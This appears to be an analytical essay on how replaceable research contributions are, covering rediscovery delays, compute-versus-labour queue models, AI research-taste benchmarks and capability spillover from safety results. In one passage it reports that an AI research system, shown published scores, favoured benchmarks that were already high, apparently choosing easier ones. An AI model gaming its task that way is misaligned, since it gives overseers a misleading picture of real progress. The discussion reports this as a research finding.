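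An idea's importance is separate from how long it would have taken someone else to find it. Suppose one idea makes training 50% more efficient, but a rival would have published it three weeks later. Another makes training only 2% more efficient, but nobody else would have found it for four years. The first is the bigger discovery, but if you multiply each gain by its delay, the second author contributed almost three times as much as the first, leaving aside any later work that built on either idea.

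### A simple model of the wait

Suppose that n teams search for an idea independently and each finds it at a constant rate of h a year. After one team succeeds, the chance that none of the others would have found the idea within t more years is e^(−(n−1)ht). Without the successful team, the average wait would have been

1 / ((n−1)h)

With ten teams and a rate of 20% a year for each, the average wait for a second team to have the idea is 1 / (9 × 0.2) years, or about 6.7 months. Half of the waits are shorter than 4.6 months, and about one in six is longer than a year. A constant rate means the other teams are no closer to success on the day of the discovery than when they started. If some had nearly finished, the real delay would be shorter.

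The 6.7 months applies only to a team that has already made the discovery. When the teams start, the expected wait for the first discovery is 6 months with ten teams and 6.7 months with nine. The tenth team therefore speeds up the discovery by only about 20 days on average, because nine times out of ten another team would have made it first anyway. The 20 days is the relevant figure for a researcher deciding whether to start a project, and the 6.7 months for one deciding whether to publish a finished result.

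Teams are rarely independent, because they read the same papers and share assumptions about what is worth trying. Suppose that for half of the ideas a team finds, each of the other nine teams would find the idea at a rate of 20% a year. For the other half, a shared assumption makes the idea look hopeless to all nine, and each team's rate is only 2%. The average wait is then about three years. If each team's rate were 11% for every idea, which is the same on average, the wait would be only about a year. Adding teams helps much less when they share a blind spot, because the others will probably overlook an idea that one team overlooks.

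AI has had at least one such blind spot. Developers followed the Kaplan rule for about two years before Hoffmann and colleagues corrected it in 2022.

### How common are multiple discoveries?

In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently, according to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?* Kelly (2010) describes how they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. In one case, at least six men claimed to have independently applied electricity to railways.

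The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, when he hypothesized that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", even those with only one known discoverer (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). His examples included Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished that other scientists later made again. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton added that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem.

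Lists like these can't show how common multiple discoveries are, because they leave out everything that only one person discovered. They probably also favour famous discoveries, which are more likely to cause disputes over who was first. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that instead start from a whole population of projects or results.

| Population | Sign of a multiple discovery | Share |
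|---|---|---|
| Projects of 1,947 academics, 1966 | Somebody else published first | About 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | Another team was confidentially depositing a closely related structure | 2.9% |
| New terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | Several papers introduced the term in the same year | 5.6%, probably too high |
| US patent applications, 1996–2012 | A formal dispute over who invented first | 0.02% |

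The first figure is an extrapolation from the survey, in which 1.2% of the academics said someone had already beaten them to their current project. Clancy doubles this because the projects were perhaps half finished on average. But because most researchers work on many projects, 63% had been beaten to at least one during their careers.

Michaël Bikard, who studies innovation, used an algorithm to find recent cases. It looks for pairs of papers that later papers repeatedly cite together inside the same brackets, because such pairs probably report the same discovery. It found 10,927 pairs among 29.3 million biomedical papers. Clancy warns against dividing one number by the other, because the algorithm can only detect a pair if both papers have at least five citations and enough of the citing papers are available in full.

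Clancy then estimates how long rediscovery would take. If the chance that someone else publishes a given idea is 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is 54–67%. In the waiting-time model, the average delay is then 33 to 50 years. The nine remaining teams in the earlier example have a combined rate of 180% a year, at least 60 times higher, so that example describes an unusually crowded race.

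Important ideas attract more competition, at least when people can recognize their importance in advance. In one study, the most popular group of related proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Structures that several teams found independently received 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for other structures. If the yearly chance of rediscovery is 10%, the chance that nobody finds the idea within 20 years is 12%. Clancy concludes that the longest delays probably affect ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards.

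These calculations assume the chance stays constant. It could rise as researchers learn more about related problems, or fall as they turn to other topics.

Wars are a rough test, because they can cut scientists off from each other for years. During the First World War, citations to papers from enemy countries fell by 85%, and the topics that scientists on the two sides worked on grew steadily further apart. After the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem he had been unable to solve for 20 years, and learned that Soviet scientists had already done a lot of work on such problems. But Soviet research doesn't seem to have transformed American mathematics when it arrived, so perhaps both sides already knew the most important results.

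Li, Lin and Wu (2025) defend Merton's view in *Is Science Inevitable?* with a much larger sample. They selected 12,564 highly cited papers that had largely displaced the earlier work they built on, and counted a multiple discovery whenever several of these papers had the same most-cited source. For example, Alonzo Church in 1936 and Alan Turing in 1937 both reformulated Gödel's incompleteness theorems. But two papers can improve on the same source in different ways, so the method probably counts some distinct discoveries as duplicates. It also doesn't measure how long the second discovery would have taken without the first.

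Their other result is more useful for estimating delays. Merton's model treated discoveries as independent events, which would make it very rare for many people to find the same thing. Li and colleagues found many more such cases than the model predicts, both in their own data and in three other collections, including Merton's 264 cases. You would expect this if some problems attract far more attention than others. We can therefore infer little about any particular idea from an average rate of rediscovery.

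### After a leading scientist dies

The death of a leading scientist shows what a field does without one of its main contributors. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. They compared these scientists' subfields with similar subfields whose leading scientist was still alive.

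After the scientist's death, former collaborators published 20.7% less in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more. The increase grew over time and offset the decline within five years. It was largest for the most influential work, with non-collaborators publishing about 38% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations.

A field can replace a star scientist's output within a few years, but with different ideas. The new contributors mostly came from other fields, drew on different literature and did not build on the star's work. The study counts papers and citations, so it can't show how long anyone took to reach the discoveries the star would have made.

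The results also conflict with the waiting-time model's assumption that removing one team doesn't change how fast the others work. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the stars, and found little sign that the stars had used their influence over funding or journals to keep others out. They caution against applying the results to fields where researchers work together differently, as they probably do in large AI laboratories.

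### From o1-preview to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The company said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length, but gave few details. DeepSeek showed a preview version of its own reasoning model, R1, 69 days later, on 20 November. It released R1 and a description of its method on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview.

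These intervals probably understate how long DeepSeek would have taken if OpenAI had never built o1, because from September DeepSeek knew that the approach worked and was worth an expensive training run. Suppose a laboratory has ten plausible approaches, only one of which works, and testing each takes four months. It would need 22 months on average to find the one that works, but only four if it already knew which one to test. If five laboratories each tried the approaches in a random order, the first success would still take almost nine months on average.

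DeepSeek may already have been working towards a reasoning model, though. In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, it published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1. The more progress it had made by September, the less time o1 saved it. The release dates also leave out the time OpenAI spent developing its method before anyone outside knew about it.

The seven months an academic team took to build RoseTTAFold after AlphaFold 2 are misleading for the same reason, as is the general lag of open-weight models. Both measure how quickly followers can reproduce something they have seen working. A developer that withholds the details of a method is therefore only partly protected, because rivals can learn from the released product which approach to try.

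### Do breakthroughs narrow the search?

If a breakthrough draws most researchers into the same line of work, it also changes which ideas they are likely to find next. Lu, Bao and colleagues looked for this effect in 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025 (*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, 2026). They picked the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and used a Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly attention was spread across keywords. The coefficient is 0 if every keyword gets equal attention and close to 1 if a few get nearly all of it.

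The coefficient was roughly flat until 2017, when the Transformer was introduced, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 within eight years. AI's share of computer-science papers grew from 40% to over 55% in the same period. Of researchers' 918,862 changes of field, 53.81% were moves into AI.

The last figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because the only categories were AI, systems and theory. If equal numbers entered and left AI and nobody moved between the other two, half of all moves would end in AI. The better evidence is that AI gained more researchers than it lost in every year, according to Lu and colleagues.

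They also tried to measure the supply of ideas by treating each noun in a title or abstract as an idea. A noun starts to count when at least ten papers use it in each of two consecutive years, and stops counting after three years below that level. New nouns became more common after AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, and again after the Transformer. Each time, the number of nouns in use later fell below a fitted growth curve, and the shortfall was larger after the Transformer. They conclude that bigger breakthroughs use up more of the variety from which the next one could come. They concede that the period since 2022 is too short for a firm conclusion about large language models.

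There is fairly good evidence that attention has narrowed, since the result holds with five, ten or fifteen keywords per paper, but much weaker evidence that ideas are running out. *Study of 7.2 million papers* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that researchers can describe a new method in familiar words, and that a fashionable term need not stand for a real discovery. Computing power and investment were growing at the same time, so the Transformer may not have caused the narrowing. The data also miss much of the unpublished research at AI companies, where many of the ideas that matter for frontier models now originate.

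### Popular and unpopular lines of work

Even if ideas aren't running out, a shift of attention affects delays very unevenly. Suppose 100 teams work on two lines of research, and each team has a 2% chance per year of finding any given idea in its own line.

| Teams on the popular line | Teams on the unpopular line | Average delay, popular idea | Average delay, unpopular idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 6.7 months | 5.6 years |
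| 98 | 2 | 6.2 months | 50 years |

When eight teams switch from the unpopular line to the popular one, the delay on the popular line falls by only about two weeks, while the delay on the unpopular line becomes nine times as long.

A real delay would probably be shorter than 50 years, because an unpopular line of research can become popular. Neural networks were a minority interest for decades before AlexNet, and then many researchers moved into the field. An unpopular idea may therefore have to wait until somebody else's success draws attention to its field.

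A researcher on an unpopular line of work is hard to replace, but the result may have little effect if nobody uses it. In *The Location of Academic Institutions and Knowledge Flow to Industry*, Bikard and Marx compared cases where academics in different places made the same discovery. Company inventors tended to overlook the version from outside the main centres of commercial research in that field. So a second discoverer in an obscure place would only partly replace one at a leading laboratory, even if both published on the same day.

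A safety team worried about capability spillover should estimate how soon someone else would have the same idea by counting the groups that would probably try the same approach, rather than the papers on its general topic. Hundreds of groups may work on language models while only two are testing a particular way of monitoring them. The team should also ask whether the groups it counts share an assumption that would make them dismiss the approach, and allow for the fact that more compute or automated researchers could make them faster.

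## How replaceable would research contributions be in each case?

Untested ideas would be easiest to replace if AI systems did most of the research while compute grew slowly, because laboratories would have far more ideas than they could test. Test results would be harder to replace in that case, and so would ideas that neither people nor AI systems were inclined to try. Nobody has measured how long it takes to rediscover a contribution under these conditions, so estimates have to come from simple models.

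### A queue for experiments

Suppose a lab has 1,000 candidate ideas, 2% of which work, and enough compute to test 100 a month. The lab can't tell which ideas work, so it picks at random.

| Situation | Ideas waiting | Tests | Share of tests that succeed | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| One more average idea | 1,001 | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| Ten times as many ideas | 10,000 | 100 | 2% | 2 |
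| Twice the experiment compute | 1,000 | 200 | 2% | 4 |
| Better selection | 1,000 | 100 | 4% | 4 |
| Proof that 500 of the ideas can't work | 500 | 100 | 4% | 4 |

When compute limits how many ideas can be tested, one more average idea doesn't add to progress, because it either goes untested or replaces an idea that was just as likely to work. Choosing ideas that are twice as likely to work produces as many successes as doubling the compute.

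A success rate of 2% is realistic, at least for small tests. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes an agent that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used to speed up the training of a small language model. In two days it tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, or just under 3%. Each test took about five minutes on one chip. Frontier laboratories run much more expensive tests, so they have more to gain from choosing the right changes to test.

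At a success rate of 2%, a laboratory needs 50 tests on average to find something that works, so a paper reporting a working method can save its readers roughly that many.

If the laboratory had only 50 ideas for its 100 test slots, it would test them all and expect one success. Another average idea would add 0.02 expected successes, but extra compute or better selection would add nothing.

The queue also affects how long a good idea waits. If new proposals replace the tested ones, each good idea has a 10% chance of being tested in any month and waits ten months on average. Better selection, with a 4% success rate, cuts the wait to five months. Without better selection or more compute, a queue of 10,000 ideas raises the wait to 100 months. A flood of AI-generated ideas could therefore delay any particular good idea, even though the laboratory would find successes as often as before.

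Extra ideas are useful if the laboratory can recognise the good ones. With perfect selection, 1,000 ideas would give 20 successes, and 10,000 would give 100, one for every test. *AIM* (2026) describes automated research as this kind of problem, in which an agent has to decide which ideas to explore first because testing every plausible one is too expensive.

### How well AI systems choose experiments

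*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures experimental taste directly, by how much experiment compute a researcher needs to reach a given score. Someone who matches an expert's score with half the compute has twice the expert's taste.

In the eight tasks, the model under test only described experiments and interpreted the results. A separate AI coder, the same in every run, ran the experiments on one chip, with a limit of 40 hours of chip time. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best attempt became the standard. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had 2.3 times the experts' taste (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. Models' taste has doubled every three months since December 2025. Before that, it doubled every 14 months.

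The best score models reached with the whole budget improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Models have mainly become faster at reaching results of a given quality.

The tasks also gave quick, reliable scores, which frontier research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the taste of Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The experiments ran one after another, so doubling taste halved the time needed on one chip, which is different from halving the number of chips.

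None of the 540 model submissions that were classified contained a component new to the literature. But none of the human submissions did either, so the budget may have been too small for anyone to invent much.

*TasteVal* gives the researcher a problem and doesn't test whether it was worth choosing. *IdeaTaste* (2026) studies that choice by comparing more than 90,000 AI proposals with the work of human research communities. The AI systems did much worse, mainly at turning a promising direction into a concrete approach. This comparison favours proposals that resemble what people went on to do, so it could undervalue a good idea that nobody else had.

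### Compute grows fast and people do the research

Until about 2025, compute grew quickly and people did nearly all the research. If compute grows faster than the number of researchers, researchers become the scarce input, so good research ideas are valuable.

Popular ideas are still easy to replace, because several laboratories get bigger clusters at about the same time and can see the same new opportunities. Some ideas also work only once models are large enough. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. In his 2023 post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he says he expected some follow-up methods to work on models about a hundred times smaller than the ones they turned out to need. Researchers who waited for larger models could have avoided much of the early difficulty.

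If compute keeps growing quickly, compute-saving methods are useful but matter less than they would in a slowdown. When compute grows fivefold a year, a developer gains as much from about five months of growth as from a method that halves the compute needed. At twofold growth, the same gain takes a year. The contributions that stay hard to replace are in directions few others pursue.

### Compute grows slowly and people do the research

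If compute growth slows while laboratories keep hiring, compute becomes the scarcer input. If a lack of money slows both, the balance between compute and researchers may hardly change. In either case, ideas would at first supply a larger share of progress while becoming harder to find, but this would not necessarily make each researcher less replaceable.

The waiting-time model shows when that is true. Suppose ideas become twice as hard to find, so each team's yearly chance of finding a given idea falls from 20% to 10%.

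| Line of work | Teams | Yearly rate per team | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular, before the slowdown | 10 | 20% | 6.7 months |
| Popular, same teams | 10 | 10% | 13 months |
| Popular, 20 teams join | 30 | 10% | 4.1 months |
| Popular, half the teams leave | 5 | 10% | 2.5 years |
| Unpopular, before the slowdown | 2 | 20% | 5 years |
| Unpopular, same teams | 2 | 10% | 10 years |

If nobody changes topic, the delay doubles. But if enough people move to the popular line of research, each of them becomes more replaceable, even though ideas are scarcer. In this example, 19 teams are enough to cancel the doubling.

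People would probably move to compute-saving methods, since every lab would want them at once and engineers would have fewer large clusters to set up. A financial crisis could instead reduce the number of teams, making those that remain harder to replace. The inference holds best for work that few others attempt, as long as the slowdown doesn't make that work popular.

Access to compute would also matter more. Suppose ten teams have the same idea but only two have enough compute to test it properly. The other eight may understand the idea well, but they can't tell whether it works without a test. If each team able to test the idea succeeds at a rate of 20% a year, the average delay between the first success and the second is five years, compared with 6.7 months if all ten could test it.

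### Compute grows fast and AI systems do the research

With enough chips and AI researchers, labs could quickly try most ideas that AI systems can think of. The scarce input would then be whatever the systems still couldn't do. *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation* argues that as building things gets easier, the question becomes what to build first. METR saw no sign that compute would limit Anthropic's progress much over the next year, so this case may describe the near future.

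Cunningham and Shetty compare AI agents to robots that pick apples faster than people but can't reach the top of the tree. If agents can reach a share q of the ideas, then

share of ideas left = q · e^(−ax − by) + (1 − q) · e^(−ax)

Here x is spending on people, y is spending on agents, and a and b are the rates at which people and agents, respectively, find ideas. Agents quickly eliminate the first term but never reduce the second.

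Suppose there are 100 ideas and agents can find 50 of them. People, given their budget, would find 60% of those 50 and 60% of the rest, or 60 ideas in total. Agents would also find 30 of those 60, so the two groups together would find 80. Without people, the field would lose only 30 ideas, so half of the 60 that people would have found were fully replaceable.

A second copy of an agent may add little because it can reach only the same ideas as the first. On a loose reading of the evidence from March 2026, Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents can add between a week and a month of professional work on well-defined problems before stalling. A stronger generation of agents can then go further, so an idea just beyond the current agents' reach might wait only until the next generation, which would come sooner if training compute were growing fast.

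In the model, progress depends only on thinking, not on compute for experiments. But Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to struggle more with pre-training than with improving prompts, because a realistic pre-training test takes longer and costs more. People who contribute to pre-training may therefore stay hard to replace for longer than people who write better prompts.

### Compute grows slowly and AI systems do the research

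If researchers have more ideas than they have the compute to test, the queue of untested ideas matters most. Another average idea would be nearly worthless, while test results and the chips to produce them would be valuable.

Good experimental taste would also be valuable, but the people who have it might be replaceable. In *TasteVal*, an average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. If every laboratory can rent the same model, choosing experiments well gives none of them an advantage, and a human who specializes in it would be easy to replace.

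AI systems might also need fewer tests. Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments instead of waiting. It used its chip time 1.38 times as efficiently, at 53% higher cost, but the interval for the efficiency ratio is 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. Models are also getting better at predicting experimental results. They have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best achievable prediction, and on the current trend would close 90% of it by October 2030. A laboratory could use such predictions to skip tests whose results are nearly certain.

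Better taste could also strengthen the loop from better AI to faster research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by about 15%, but they estimate the actual gain at about 9%. Their estimate leaves out taste. Jaffe and Sherburn include it and find that the loop would sustain itself over most of the plausible range if AI directed all experiments and no research money went to people. If people still received a third of research spending, the loop could not sustain itself once experiments took more than about 30% of that spending, and OpenAI's experiments probably take more than that already. Jaffe and Sherburn's results assume that taste measured on one chip carries over to frontier research.

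Blind spots could last longest in this case. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) had one system, The AI Scientist v2, generate 1,000 research ideas. When the prompt included the best published scores, the system favored benchmarks with already high scores, which suggests it chose easier ones. Without the scores, its choices were more evenly spread. A thousand copies of a system with the same preference are more like one research team than a thousand. If laboratories rely on a few similar models and have no compute to spare for unusual proposals, a direction those models reject could go unexplored for years.

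### Research done before automation

Human research today is also more replaceable if AI researchers will soon be able to produce the same results. Suppose people would take ten years to rediscover an unpopular result, but from the end of 2028 automated researchers could find it within weeks. A team that publishes it at the end of 2026 brings it forward by about two years rather than ten. In general, a team can bring a result forward by no more than the time left until automated researchers would find it.

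The limit applies only if somebody assigns the AI researchers to the problem. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), Vladimir Nesov argues that even a very incomplete research agenda could help later AI systems choose what to work on. Without it, people would have to rely more on the systems' own judgement. So human research could matter even if people had no hope of finishing it themselves.

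In the comments on Nesov's post, Nikola Jurkovic objected that labs' AI researchers are unlikely to pursue directions that lab leaders don't respect. johnswentworth replied that outsiders could use nearly the same models without any leader's approval, because no lab keeps its lead for long. Lucas Teixeira answered that labs would still control the compute. Slow compute growth strengthens Teixeira's point for research that needs experiments, but the point hardly affects theory. Charbel-Raphaël thought that short timelines make long-term research about ten times less useful, partly because the time could go to more urgent safety work.

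*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025) compares two ways early human work could matter. If AI output adds to human output, 10 units of human research make up about 1% of the total after AI contributes another 1,000. If AI instead multiplies what people know, each unit of expertise built today might be worth ten later, because people with that expertise can direct and judge the AI systems' work.

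In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) argues that cheap execution makes senior researchers who can set directions much more valuable, and he doesn't expect AI to replace their judgement within 18 months. The *TasteVal* results already weaken the case for paying people to design experiments within a given problem. They don't contradict his claim about choosing the problem, and *IdeaTaste* gives it some support.

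### When a safety result speeds up capabilities

Safety research can improve capabilities in several ways. According to *When is AI safety research harmful*, a system that learns human values may need a very good model of human psychology, which would be useful for many other tasks. A safety method can also save compute, and it is easier to calculate how that affects the pace of progress.

If a result raises effective compute by a factor s, and effective compute otherwise grows by a factor G each year, the result brings a given capability forward by

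ln s / ln G years

A result can't bring capabilities forward by more than the time others would have needed to find it. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the 5% improvement found by the team studying how to monitor models brings capabilities forward by about 7 days. If growth slows to twofold, the same improvement brings them forward by 26 days. Capability spillover from a given result therefore matters more in a slowdown.

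A method that reduces the compute needed for experiments also speeds up research. With σ = 0.5 and equal starting weights, a 5% compute saving on experiments raises research effort by only 0.4% when compute is ten times as abundant as labour, but by 4.5% when labour is ten times as abundant as compute. A safety result that saves compute would therefore speed up capabilities most in a laboratory with many AI researchers and too few chips. The effect would last longest if few others were working on the approach.

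With automation, publishing an average suggestion matters less, since AI systems could soon produce the same one and laboratories might not have the compute to test it. Publishing a result that AI systems could test with little compute also gives a shorter head start. But if a safety team has already run a test that takes a lot of compute, publishing the result saves compute that automated researchers badly need. AI systems that read every new paper might also put an obscure result to use quickly. A team worried about spillover therefore has more reason to hesitate before publishing detailed results and working code than before publishing a general idea.

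### Does faster progress now mean slower progress later?

Christiano thinks speeding up capabilities does less harm than it seems to, partly because delayed progress would be made up later. He argues in his 2023 post that if researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer. Progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once people noticed what the models could do. He also thinks that delaying spending leaves room for it to grow faster later, and he would rather transformative AI arrive when training runs cost $10 billion than when they cost $1 billion. He expects most effective safety work to happen when researchers have systems that are close to being dangerous, so he values time with advanced systems more than extra time beforehand.

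He also considered RLHF fairly replaceable, because other developers would have needed it once it mattered commercially and other methods could do much of what it does. His "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

One commenter estimated that ChatGPT alone had led to about $10 billion of investment and credited much of its success to RLHF. Christiano estimated the effect of releasing ChatGPT at 1 to 4 weeks, while the commenter estimated 8 to 16 weeks. The commenter also worried that ChatGPT had drawn Google and Microsoft into a race, which these estimates don't include.

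Another reply was that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, working on it early was neutral at best. The answer was that doing the work sooner and differently still matters. This applies to harms as well as benefits, so replaceability can't be a reason to discount the harm without also discounting the benefit. The harm and benefit could still differ in size if safety researchers used the extra time better than capabilities researchers did. A third commenter objected to the idea that progress would catch up later, because it would be better if people then decided not to rush.

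A compute slowdown weakens Christiano's argument in one respect. Suppose developers hold back for two years and then want to catch up. If money and chips would have allowed fivefold growth a year, they can expand 25-fold. If shortages would have allowed only twofold growth a year, they can expand at most fourfold. With less room to catch up, a change in the pace of progress now, whether it speeds up or slows down, is more likely to have a lasting effect.

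The reason for the slowdown also matters. If developers can't expand because AI earns too little, a useful result could bring in revenue that pays for more chips, so faster progress now would also speed up later progress. If spending is about to reach a firm ceiling, reaching it a year early gives only a temporary lead, and Christiano's argument is stronger. The gap in spending that worried him has also narrowed since 2023, because the largest training systems now cost well over $10 billion.

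Slow growth also gives safety researchers more time with each generation of models. At 15-fold annual growth in effective compute, a tenfold increase takes about ten months, but at twofold growth it takes more than three years. That weakens the case for speeding up AI progress to study more advanced systems.

If AI systems do the research, a shortage of compute could also create a backlog of untested ideas. In the queue example, a sudden tenfold increase in compute would produce 20 successes in the first month instead of two. An abrupt jump could then follow slow progress, as Christiano feared, but new chips would cause it rather than a change in what people believed about AI.

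### The four cases compared

The judgements about AI systems' taste and reach rest on Jaffe and Sherburn, *IdeaTaste*, and Cunningham and Shetty. The delays and the size of the spillover come from the queue and the waiting-time model, and nobody has checked them against real discoveries.

| Case | Scarce input | Delay of a typical idea | Hard to replace | Capability spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
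| Fast compute, people | Researchers | Months if popular, years if not | Unpopular directions | Small, since growing compute soon matches it |
| Slow compute, people | Compute if hiring continues, otherwise both | Longer, unless many people switch to the topic | Large tests, unpopular directions | Larger and often longer-lasting |
| Fast compute, AI systems | Choice of problems | Short within AI's reach, otherwise until better models arrive | Problem choice, ideas beyond AI's reach | Usually brief |
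| Slow compute, AI systems | Experiment compute | Almost none for a suggestion, possibly long for a tested result | Access to compute, expensive results, directions AI dismisses | Small for suggestions, largest for tested methods that save compute |
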